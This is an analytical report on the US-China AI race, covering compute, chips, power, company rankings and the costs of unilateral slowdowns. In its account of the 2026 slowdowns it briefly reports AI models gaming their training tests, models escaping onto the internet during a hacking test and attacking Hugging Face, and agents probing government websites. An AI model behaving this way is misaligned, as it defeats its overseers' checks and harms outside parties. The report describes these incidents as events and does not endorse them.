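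Better models can strengthen the loop by letting the same chip do more valuable work. Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Dylan Patel has seen AI laboratories agree to rent H100s for $2.40 an hour, even though the chips were a few years old. If revenue per gigawatt doubled to $30 billion, it could pay for growth of up to 60% a year, and the American build-out would hardly need outside money. China couldn't copy this quickly, because it doesn't have enough chips to serve that many customers.

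There is little sign yet of the faster American growth that Dylan Patel expects from this spending. IANS's *IMF sees US growth at 2.3 pc through 2027* (2026) reports that the IMF forecasts growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, supported partly by AI investment. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) noted that imports offset much of the effect of technology spending on American GDP. When an American company buys a chip made in Taiwan with Korean memory, much of the money goes abroad.

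In the opposite case, American companies build too much and investors lose confidence. JPMorganChase expects technology companies' share of bond issuance to rise from 4% in 2026 to a "manageable" 10% in 2030, but disappointing returns would do more harm if companies had more debt. One way to estimate the effect of a bust is to assume, in the earlier chip-supply scenarios, that American companies halve construction in 2030, to 37 gigawatts a year, and never raise it again.

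| Year China adds more compute than the United States | Without a bust | With a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Chinese ramp | 2034 | 2031 |
| Slow Chinese ramp | 2046 | 2038 |

The United States wouldn't lose its lead immediately after a bust, because its data centres would still be there. In the fast ramp, it would have more total compute until 2034. A bust might also make compute cheaper for AI research. But it would help China catch up far more than decades of slightly faster GDP growth would.

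China has already built more data centres than it can use. JPMorganChase cites estimates that up to 80% of them may be idle, largely because they lack advanced chips. But China's government could keep paying for construction through a slump, while American companies depend more on investors who want a return.

### Power or chips?

According to JPMorganChase, China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and the United States 4,670. Since 2019, China's output has grown by about 420 terawatt-hours a year and America's by 37. If those rates continued, China would generate 2.4 times as much as the United States in 2027, 3 times as much in 2035 and 3.5 times as much in 2045. BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3.4 terawatts of generating capacity by 2030, nearly six times as much as the United States. Much of China's new capacity will be solar and wind, which on average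 produce well below their maximum output.

American data centres need electricity generation to grow much faster than it has recently. One gigawatt of servers running all year uses about 11 terawatt-hours, including cooling and losses. The United States is adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which will need about 220 terawatt-hours a year, as much as the growth in American generation since 2019. The 3 gigawatts that China is adding in the same scenarios will need 33 terawatt-hours a year, and China's annual generation grows by that much in about a month.

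Dylan Patel still thinks chips are a tighter limit than power in the United States. The grid keeps capacity in reserve for the hottest few hours of the year. If batteries and standby plants covered those hours, data centres could use roughly another 200 gigawatts, though changing the rules to allow this would be hard. Companies can also generate power on site with gas turbines, ship engines or fuel cells, and he expects about half of new data-centre capacity to be powered this way by 2030.

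On-site power is expensive, but chips cost much more. Generation at $3,500 a kilowatt costs more than twice as much as an efficient gas plant. A gigawatt of it costs $3.5 billion, or 7% of the cost of the data centre it powers. Doubling the price of power would add only about ten cents to the $1.40 hourly cost of an H100.

Workers and local politics may be harder problems. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas, so building 100 gigawatts at once could take 400,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. JPMorganChase also cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centres in their area.

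China has plenty of power but too few good chips. Its electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour on average, compared with 18 cents in the United States. But if a Chinese gigawatt supports only 0.4 times as much computation as an American one, China needs 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computation. It would then spend 20 cents on electricity for every 18 cents spent in the United States, so its cheap power roughly cancels out the inefficiency of its chips. Electricity is also much cheaper than the US average at some American sites, including Dallas, where it costs 6 to 8 cents.

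Electricity would help China more once its chips improve or become plentiful. Dylan Patel thinks chip production might catch up with demand by 2035, and energy costs would then matter more. In the fast ramp, the 50 gigawatts China adds in 2029 would need about 550 terawatt-hours a year, more than its grid has been adding annually, so even China would have to expand its electricity supply faster. Power is unlikely to decide who leads in 2027, but it could give China a significant advantage from the mid-2030s.

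### If the explosion depends on factories

Forethought argues that a later intelligence explosion is more likely to depend on chip production, which could favour China. AI can improve software using existing chips, so software progress can be very fast and will probably come first. Making more chips is slower because it requires building factories, machine tools and power stations. If AI arrives late because software research turned out to be hard, better software alone may not be enough to drive an intelligence explosion.

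The country with the most chips has the advantage in a software explosion, but in an industrial explosion, how fast each country can double its production also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States makes five times as many chips as China when AI starts to run the factories, and that American production doubles every year. China would catch up in seven years if its production doubled every nine months, and in a little over two years if it doubled every six months.

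China's large industrial sector and long experience of building quickly make a shorter doubling time plausible. China also makes many of the less advanced parts that data centres need, such as transformers, switchgear and batteries. But ordinary industry is only partly useful for making advanced chips, and a country with a lot of it may still lack EUV machines.

The United States can also use its allies' factories, including those in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Together they may be able to expand chip production faster than China, although they would have to coordinate across borders and protect Taiwan. Forethought's claim is therefore much stronger for 2045 than for 2035. By 2045 China will probably have had time to build its own lithography machines, and it would then be able to apply its skill at expanding factories to the whole chip supply chain.

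### Does population count once AI replaces labour?

Population matters much less if AI can do most jobs, because a country could then add workers by adding chips. Dwarkesh Patel mentions an estimate that an H100 performs about as many operations a second as a human brain, though he calls such numbers "hand wave-y". If one H100 could do one person's job around the clock, it would do about as much work as four people working 40-hour weeks.

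Today's models can't easily replace workers, but once AI is capable enough, Nvidia's chips from 2026 alone, equal to 23 million H100s, could do the work of about 97 million people. China's working-age population would take almost 13 years to fall by that much at the pace projected for the 2030s. Huawei's chips from 2026 could do the work of fewer than 4 million people, so a shortage of chips would hurt China far more than a shortage of people.

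Workers would still matter for a while, because robots may take years to replace builders, electricians and factory workers. A country with many of these workers could expand its industry sooner. Pensions for older people also use money that a government could spend on chips. China already had 23 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age at the end of 2025, according to *China's 60-plus population reaches 323 million, accounting for 23 percent of population* (Chen, 2026).

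The population argument is weak whether advanced AI arrives early or late. If it arrives in 2027, China's workforce will have barely shrunk. If it arrives in 2045, less advanced AI and robots will probably already be doing some of the missing workers' jobs. Population would matter most if AI stayed too weak to replace many workers until the 2040s and then improved suddenly.

### India, the European Union and the Gulf

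A later date would help India more than any other large country outside the leading two, but India starts far behind. Its economy is worth $4.15 trillion in 2026, and the IMF expects it to be the world's third largest by 2031, according to Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026*. If it grew by 6.5% a year, it would be worth about $7 trillion in 2035 and $14 trillion in 2045 at today's prices. Even the 2045 figure is smaller than China's economy now. Outlook Business reports that India's share of world GDP at purchasing power parity may not pass China's until about 2060.

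India's workforce should keep growing into the 2040s, and the country could become a major market and a host for data centres. But it has only 3.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds, compared with 53.7 in the United States and 31.9 in China, according to JPMorganChase. India would probably lead at the frontier only if advanced AI arrived well after 2045 or the way companies build AI changed substantially.

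The European Union (EU) has 11.9 gigawatts of data centres, but its greatest strength is in chipmaking machines. ASML in the Netherlands and its German suppliers can slow every other country's chip production. A later date would give the EU more time to build its own data centres and AI companies, but it would also give China time to replace ASML's machines, and the EU would then lose much of its influence over who leads. The populations of Germany, Italy and Spain have already peaked, according to the UN Population Division, so the EU can't count on a growing workforce.

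The Gulf states have money, energy and few people. The Middle East had just 1.1 gigawatts of data centres in JPMorganChase's figures, so if advanced AI arrived in 2027, the Gulf would mainly be an investor in American companies. A later arrival could suit it better, because cheap energy will matter more when chips are plentiful, and a small population will matter less when AI does most of the work. But the Gulf states would still depend on other countries for chips and models, and the conflict with Iran could damage both their finances and their data centres. They seem more likely to strengthen one of the leaders than to become one.

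### The trends ranked by size

Returns on AI investment could change the lead soonest, and would probably change it the most before 2035. Industrial capacity might matter even more in the 2040s, but only if China can make the machines that chip factories need. The waiting times below are rough judgements, counted from 2026.

| Trend | Possible size | Years before it matters | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
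| Returns on AI investment | A bust brings forward the year China adds more compute by 3 to 8 years | 1–4 | The United States if returns are high, China if they are poor |
| Capacity to build chips and machines | China could overcome a 5-to-1 disadvantage in 2 to 7 years once AI runs the factories | 10–20 | Probably China |
| Electricity | China generates 2.3 times as much now and perhaps 3 times as much in 2035 | 5–10 | China |
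| GDP growth | China rises from 66% of American GDP in 2027 to 77% in 2045 | 10–20 | China, slightly |
| Working-age population | China's falls by 15% between 2027 and 2045 | 10–20 | The United States, slightly |

The GDP forecasts already allow for China's shrinking workforce, so adding the two effects together would count it twice.

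## Which companies would lead at an earlier or a later date?

High returns on AI investment would help the United States, but a few companies would collect most of them. At the moment Anthropic and OpenAI hold the frontier between them. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent pace. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 in the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

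Scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September cover more companies. The last column converts each gap into months at 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model by mid-August 2026 | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
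| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Google moved to within three months of the leaders in October, when its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) called this the closest Google had come since February. Less than a month later, Fable 5.2 left Argon seven months behind.

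The order also depends on which tests are used. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third and Google seventh, behind Moonshot and Z.ai. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first topped Epoch's index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and finance, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged it bad at software engineering. That weakness could matter if the race is to automate AI research, since much of that work is programming.

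### How often first place changes hands

First place on Epoch's index passed from one company to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026:

| Date | New leader | Model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
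| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 bring the total to eleven changes in the lead, or roughly one every three months since February 2024. Individual models lose the top place even faster. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but Epoch AI calculates that the next 17 models to lead did so for a median of about seven weeks.

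Many of these changes were very small. Only o1-mini's score was clearly above the old leader's, given Epoch's margins of error. An earlier version of the index put Fable 5 slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so that version doesn't show the June change.

OpenAI led for 1,020 of the 1,183 days between the releases of GPT-4 and Fable 5, or 86% of the time. Anthropic and Google each took the lead twice and held it for 16 to 84 days each time. No other company has led. So the same small group of companies has stayed at the front, though their order changes often.

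### How a better model pays for more compute

Dylan Patel thinks this group will shrink to two, for reasons he gives in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Renting AI compute costs about $10–15 million per megawatt a year. A company with an ordinary open model can earn slightly more than that by selling its answers. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, because customers pay far more for the best model. It can therefore outbid other companies for new data centres, use them to train a better model, and charge even more.

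Suppose two companies each rent 1,000 megawatts at $13 million per megawatt, and each uses 40% of it to serve customers and the rest for research and training. The leader earns $50 million from each megawatt that serves customers, or $20 billion in total. After paying $13 billion in rent, it has $7 billion left, which would rent another 540 megawatts. The follower earns $15 million per megawatt, or $6 billion in total, and loses $7 billion. It can continue only if investors or another business cover the loss. (Salaries and other costs would make both results worse.)

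The price of compute limits this process. At $20 million per megawatt, the leader in the example would have nothing left over. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to buy 70% of the world's new compute in 2028. He also thinks their revenue could reach $70–80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, which in the example would let them pay about $30 million per megawatt.

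Companies that own finished data centres have already used this to take a share of the profit. SpaceX has rented out compute for $25–40 million per megawatt, enough to recover its investment in about a year. Chip and memory makers can raise their prices too. But Patel expects most compute to stay below $20 million per megawatt through 2027, because developers usually need a signed customer before they can borrow to build.

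The economist Brad DeLong doubts that the best model will keep earning so much. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, he argues that models are becoming interchangeable and that pricing power will move to companies that package procedures and judgement for customers. The top scores on Epoch AI's index were indeed close together for most of 2026, but small differences in score can matter a lot in practice. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Customers are also willing to pay Anthropic several times the cost of its compute, which is evidence against DeLong's view, at least for now.

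### Could two companies hold most of the world's compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic each started 2026 with two gigawatts of compute or slightly less, and Patel expects both to end the year with more than five. They are taking about 30% of the compute added worldwide this year. Based on contracts already signed, he expects them to take 40–50% in 2027. He thinks they will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028 if nothing intervenes.

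The table below tests that forecast using the worldwide figures from the earlier chip-supply scenarios. It assumes that each year's chips do twice as much work per watt as the previous year's, which fits his estimate that each new generation is three to five times as efficient as the last.

| | Share of that year's additions | Gigawatts held by the two | Share of world gigawatts | Share of usable compute |
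|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | – | 4 | 8% | 8% |
| End of 2026 | 30% | 13 | 16% | 20% |
| End of 2027 | 45% | 36 | 27% | 36% |
| End of 2028, lower case | 50% | 71 | 35% | 45% |
| End of 2028, higher case | 75% | 88 | 44% | 61% |

The two companies would need about 58% of the compute added in 2028 to hold more than half of all usable compute. Patel's forecast is therefore possible but not yet certain, because their share would have to keep rising beyond the contracts he knows about. He also forecasts only their combined share, without explaining which company would be ahead.

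Both companies might choose to slow their own growth. Dwarkesh Patel expects them to move compute from customers to research, because a better model could bring larger profits later. He points out that this could annoy shareholders once the companies are public. If a company had 20 gigawatts of compute and could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt, moving a tenth of that compute to research would cost it $200 billion a year in revenue.

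### What could unseat the leaders?

A fall in investment is the quickest threat. SemiAnalysis expects about $11 trillion of AI investment from 2024 to 2029, about $5 trillion of it from debt. Investors are already nervous. The Nasdaq 100, a share index with many technology companies, lost about $1.8 trillion after votes on data centres in early November, according to a headline in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have little to fall back on in a crash, because Anthropic first made a profit in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI may have followed in the third. Google and Meta could probably keep training models for longer because they have large advertising businesses, although they now spend all their spare cash on data centres and borrow more.

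They also have hardware. Google designs its own AI chips and sells some of them to Anthropic. Meta and SpaceX are building data centres before they have customers for them, and Patel calls these two the only plausible candidates for third place. Google's October results make it at least as plausible a candidate. But all three would make more money renting compute to Anthropic than competing with it if Anthropic will pay more for a megawatt than their own models can earn from it. SpaceX has already accepted such a deal. A short lease lets it take the compute back later, which could matter if its own models improve.

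A company with enough money and chips can catch up quickly. At the start of April 2026, Meta's best model on Epoch's index was a year old, and the frontier had passed its score 19 months earlier. Meta then released Muse Spark, which was less than five months behind the frontier. xAI was only two years old in July 2025, when its Grok 4 came within about two weeks of the frontier. Neither company has reached first place, and the last few months of the gap may be the hardest to close.

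A new technical approach could help an outsider, but the most recent one, reasoning models, gave OpenAI its clearest lead since GPT-4. DeepSeek outscored OpenAI's first reasoning model about four months later. If an outsider had an equally good idea, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably copy it too, and they would have far more compute to apply to it. To stay ahead, the outsider would have to keep its method secret for longer than OpenAI did, or find one that needs much less compute. An outsider is more likely to find such a method in ten years than in two.

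Anyone can rent chips, download an open-weight model such as Kimi and sell its answers cheaply, so the leading companies can charge high prices only for work that open models can't do. If the leaders stop releasing better models, for safety or other reasons, open models catch up with the models they sell and the leaders' revenue per megawatt falls.

Limits on data centre construction would probably slow concentration without replacing the leaders. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) reports that nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres before the November elections, and that 70% of the American capacity planned for 2028 is in 13 states. If all building stopped at the end of 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic would stay at 36% of usable compute in the table above. But their rivals couldn't build either, and scarce compute would cost more, which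 would favour the companies that earn the most from it.

### A government takeover

Forethought expects one of today's leading companies to lead if AI research is automated in 2027. For 2035, it includes a government AI project among the possible leaders. A government starting from nothing would need a lot of money and time. In the lower case above, OpenAI and Anthropic would average about 35 gigawatts at the end of 2028, and matching that capacity at $50 billion a gigawatt would cost about $1.8 trillion.

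Taking over an existing company would be much cheaper for the government and could happen at short notice. The same researchers could keep using the same chips, so the best model might not change, but the government would decide who could use it. The government could also merge the two leading companies. Scott Alexander roughly estimates that doubling one company's compute adds four to seven months to its lead, though that probably overstates the gain, and a merger could lose time and staff.

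The US government already has ways to control a company without owning it. Dylan Patel notes that Anthropic says it had to stop giving foreign employees access to its Mythos model for a while. He expects officials to limit the internal use of future models too. If a company came close to automating AI research in 2027, this kind of control seems more likely than a full takeover, because officials could impose it within days. A formal state project becomes more plausible in the 2030s, when governments will have had longer to plan one.

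### China's wide field of competitors

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, some of them from unexpected industries. In June 2026, for example, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

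Epoch's scores support this. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the company with the best Chinese model changed ten times, among Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, while the company with the best model in the world changed three times. By December, a fifth Chinese company, MiniMax, was ahead of the others on the Artificial Analysis index.

Gul sees China's many AI companies as a strength, because the country stays close to the frontier even if one or two of them fail. More companies also make more independent attempts to find a new method. But they also have to split a small supply of chips. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese laboratories have 100–200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has much more. Ten laboratories of that size would have one to two gigawatts in total, while Anthropic alone will have more than five by the end of 2026.

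If advanced AI arrives in 2027, China's wide field of companies is probably a disadvantage, since no single company has enough compute to run large numbers of AI researchers. The government could order companies to pool their chips, but that would reduce the variety among them and still leave them behind. If chips are plentiful in China by 2035, several companies could each have enough to work at the frontier. It is very hard to guess now which of them would lead, and the winner may not yet make AI models.

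### How long do front-runners last?

The personal computer industry offers a rough comparison. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 and set the industry standard, but Compaq overtook it in sales in 1994. IBM had bought its processors from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, which both also sold to IBM's rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar weakness because they depend on chips and data centres that other companies can also buy.

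Intel's history is a closer test of Patel's argument. For more than two decades, Intel used its chip profits to build better factories, which let it make better chips. Despite this feedback, it lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC in the late 2010s, after years of delay with a single new process.

If a leader has the same chance of losing its place every year, the probability that it still leads after *t* years is e^(−t/T), where *T* is the average time that leaders last. The table applies this formula to OpenAI and Anthropic as a pair, so they lose the lead only if another company or a government takes it. *t* runs from the end of 2026 to the end of each year in the table.

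| Average time at the front | Still ahead in 2027 | In 2029 | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 82% | 55% | 17% |
| 8 years | 88% | 69% | 32% |
| 13 years, like IBM | 93% | 79% | 50% |
| 20 years, like Intel | 95% | 86% | 64% |

Two examples can't establish an average, and both are companies that eventually lost their lead. Google, by contrast, has led internet search for over twenty years. But AI companies release several generations of models in the time Intel needed for one new manufacturing process, which gives them more chances to fall behind. China's chip supply could also produce strong new competitors in the 2030s. The eight-year row therefore seems the most reasonable, with a wide margin of error for 2035.

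If AI research is automated in 2027, OpenAI or Anthropic will very probably do it first, with close to even odds between them. Anthropic has the stronger recent trend. Its Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the line Epoch fitted to earlier reasoning models, although Bogaart and her colleagues warn that this is only one result. OpenAI has the longer record of regaining first place.

By 2029 the two companies could have most of the world's usable compute, which would make them harder to catch, but there would also have been time for a crash or new limits on construction to set them back. Google would be the most likely to replace them, because it has its own chips and another source of income, and has led twice before. The odds are about two to one that someone other than these two leads in 2035. The candidates by then include Google, Meta, SpaceX, Chinese companies and state projects.

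## Does slowing down alone hand the lead to a rival?

In a *unilateral slowdown*, a country or company slows its AI development without a matching commitment from rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most likely to automate AI research first, both said in 2026 that the industry may need to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American developers that the pace of development may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

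The case against a unilateral slowdown is that rivals keep working and eventually pass the leader. If an intelligence explosion follows, they may stay ahead for good. The world then gets the same dangerous technology slightly later, perhaps from a less careful developer, so the slowdown doesn't make anyone safer. How convincing this is depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how fast rivals can move without a leader to copy.

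### A simple model

A frontier-month is the progress the leader makes in one month at normal speed. If the leader runs at a fraction *q* of its normal speed for *D* months, it gains *D* × *q* frontier-months. If the follower advances *r* frontier-months per month over the same period, it gains *D* × *r*. The lead therefore changes by *D*(*q* − *r*).

The American lead over China averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and showed no lasting trend, so *r* has been close to 1. But part of China's speed comes from copying, and a follower that catches up has less left to copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the follower makes 0.4 frontier-months of progress a month on its own, and that copying adds an amount proportional to the gap, equal to 0.6 when the gap is seven months. With a gap of *L* months, *r* is 0.4 + 0.6 × *L*/7. The table starts from a seven-month lead.

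| What the leader does | Lead afterwards if *r* stays at 1 | Lead afterwards if the follower runs out of things to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed for 6 months | 4 months | 4.7 months |
| Full stop for 7 months | None | 1.7 months |
| Full stop for 12 months | 5 months behind | 0.5 months behind |

The two versions differ more after the leader returns to full speed. If *r* stays at 1, the leader never regains the lead it lost. If the follower depends on copying, the lead grows back towards seven months, because the follower is slower than the leader whenever the gap is small. After the seven-month stop, the lead would recover from 1.7 months to about 5 within a year. The past gap fits the copying version fairly well, since it has swung between 4 and 14 months and tended to return to the middle of that range.

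The leader might not regain its lead if the follower developed AI that could automate research during the pause. The follower would then have AI researchers of its own and would no longer need to copy anyone. A seven-month pause is therefore much riskier just before AI can automate research than two years earlier.

A leader that already uses AI to speed up its research has more room to slow down. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. If a follower still moved at that historical rate, *r* would be 0.5, and Anthropic could slow to half its current speed without losing any of its lead. It could do so only until the follower had models good enough to speed up its own work.

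The effect also depends on whether one company slows down or the whole country does. A company that slows down alone faces a far greater threat from domestic rivals than from China. OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic on Epoch's index in September. If Anthropic had stopped for seven months and OpenAI had not, OpenAI would have taken first place within weeks, but the American lead over China would have shrunk by only about three weeks.

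### Safety rules cost days, and long pauses cost the lead

Most of the safety rules that American legislators have passed or debated would barely slow companies down. Scott Alexander's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mostly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and report the results.

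Alexander estimates the cost of the testing from two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, which he guesses spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. If the same work cost OpenAI $25 million, it would add about 0.1% to the cost of training GPT-6, which he put at $25–75 billion. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

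A 2% increase reduces a tenfold compute advantage to 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of 12 to 24 months, the increase shortens that lead by three to six days. The same conversion can be used to calculate how much heavier rules would shorten it.

| Increase in training cost | A tenfold advantage becomes | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9-fold | 2–3 days |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3–6 days |
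| 10% | 9.1-fold | 2–4 weeks |
| 20% | 8.3-fold | 1–2 months |
| 100% | 5-fold | 4–7 months |

Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such measures. If both were true, the measures would together double the cost of training and could use up most of a seven-month lead. But large sales of advanced chips to China could shorten the lead by as much within a year.

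His 1–2% already looks low for the precautions that companies now take voluntarily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, a narrower base than total training cost. If half of OpenAI's compute went to monitored work, monitoring would take up 10% of the total, equivalent to losing two to four weeks of lead.

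These are one-off losses. A company that permanently uses 10% of its compute for monitoring falls a few weeks behind where it would have been and then stays about that far behind. The same goes for a month of testing before each release, as long as the company can train its next model in the meantime. But the loss from a pause in training grows with every month the pause lasts. At *r* = 1, a one-year pause sets the company back 12 months, roughly 60 to 120 times the delay from a 2% increase in training costs.

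Alexander isn't sure that modest rules would slow America relative to China. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a stolen model could wipe out the whole lead at once. Rules like this would make up for three to six days of delay if they lowered the chance of losing a seven-month lead to theft by only about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Tags that let governments track chips would also make smuggling harder. Small rules now might prevent a much harsher reaction after an accident.

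### The same pause once China has its own chips

Alexander thinks the worry about falling behind China will become reasonable if strict American rules coincide with the end of China's chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. More chips would shorten America's initial lead and let Chinese companies keep up their pace when there is nothing left to copy.

The table shows the model's results for a seven-month American pause at three stages. The starting lead for 2032 is the midpoint of the three-to-six-month range that a fast Chinese build-up would imply. The other figures in the first two rows are illustrative.

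| | China short of chips, as in 2027 | China catching up, as in 2032 | Close to parity, late 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 7 months | 4.5 months | 2 months |
| China's pace without copying | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| After a seven-month stop | 1.7 months ahead | 1.6 months behind | 5 months behind |
| A year after restarting | 5 months ahead | 0.7 months ahead | 5 months behind |

These figures somewhat understate the American recovery in the last two columns, because American companies could copy Chinese companies after falling behind. Even so, losing the same seven months would be a temporary setback in 2027 but could permanently change the leader in 2037.

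A very long pause can shrink the United States' lead. If American laboratories stopped training in 2027 and waited five years, China could spend that time building chip factories. In the fast build-up scenario, China would be adding more than half as much compute each year as the United States by 2032.

### The slowdowns of 2026

American developers slowed down or held back models at least eight times in 2026:

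| Date | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded some of the training of Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its tests | 3 days of training |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to the tasks it uses in training | About a month |
| June | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government order | 12 June to 1 July |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Temporary |
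| July–August | OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest run |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models again | Until it had further safeguards |
| September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

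The June withdrawal began as an export control. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the two models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Officials first let some "trusted" American organisations back into Mythos 5 and then dropped the licence requirement, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) covers the limits on GPT-5.6 as part of the same pattern.

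OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when its models escaped onto the internet during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It says the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

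In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Hours later it paused training again, and said it expected more pauses in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Two days after Condon's report, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex to do more complex work with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

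Anthropic's slowdowns attracted less attention. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them as broken or easy to cheat. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused development of most new product features.

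### Did rivals gain capability, or only sales?

Anthropic could still train new models after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn from customers. In the mathematical model, *q* stayed close to 1, although the restrictions on foreign staff may have slowed some research. Fable 5 still had the top score on Epoch's index at the start of September.

There is little sign that Anthropic lost many sales either. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and that by the end of July its revenue was running at over $65 billion a year. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion, which disappointed its investors. Nineteen days of revenue at Anthropic's July rate would be $3.4 billion, but the actual loss must have been much smaller because Anthropic disabled only two of its models.

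OpenAI's pauses affected training, but they were short. If all its research had run at half speed for six weeks in the summer, it would have lost three weeks of progress at the frontier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would delay later releases but not the next one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra probably helped a rival more. OpenAI had to compete through October with its September model, and on 9 November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 moved about four months ahead of it. OpenAI was back in the top two before the end of the month. So the cancellation mainly benefited another American company, and only for a few weeks.

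Chinese companies didn't visibly gain ground. On the Artificial Analysis index, the American lead was still growing in the weeks before December, after both of OpenAI's pauses. The lead might have grown more without the pauses, but they were too small to show up against the year's unusually rapid progress.

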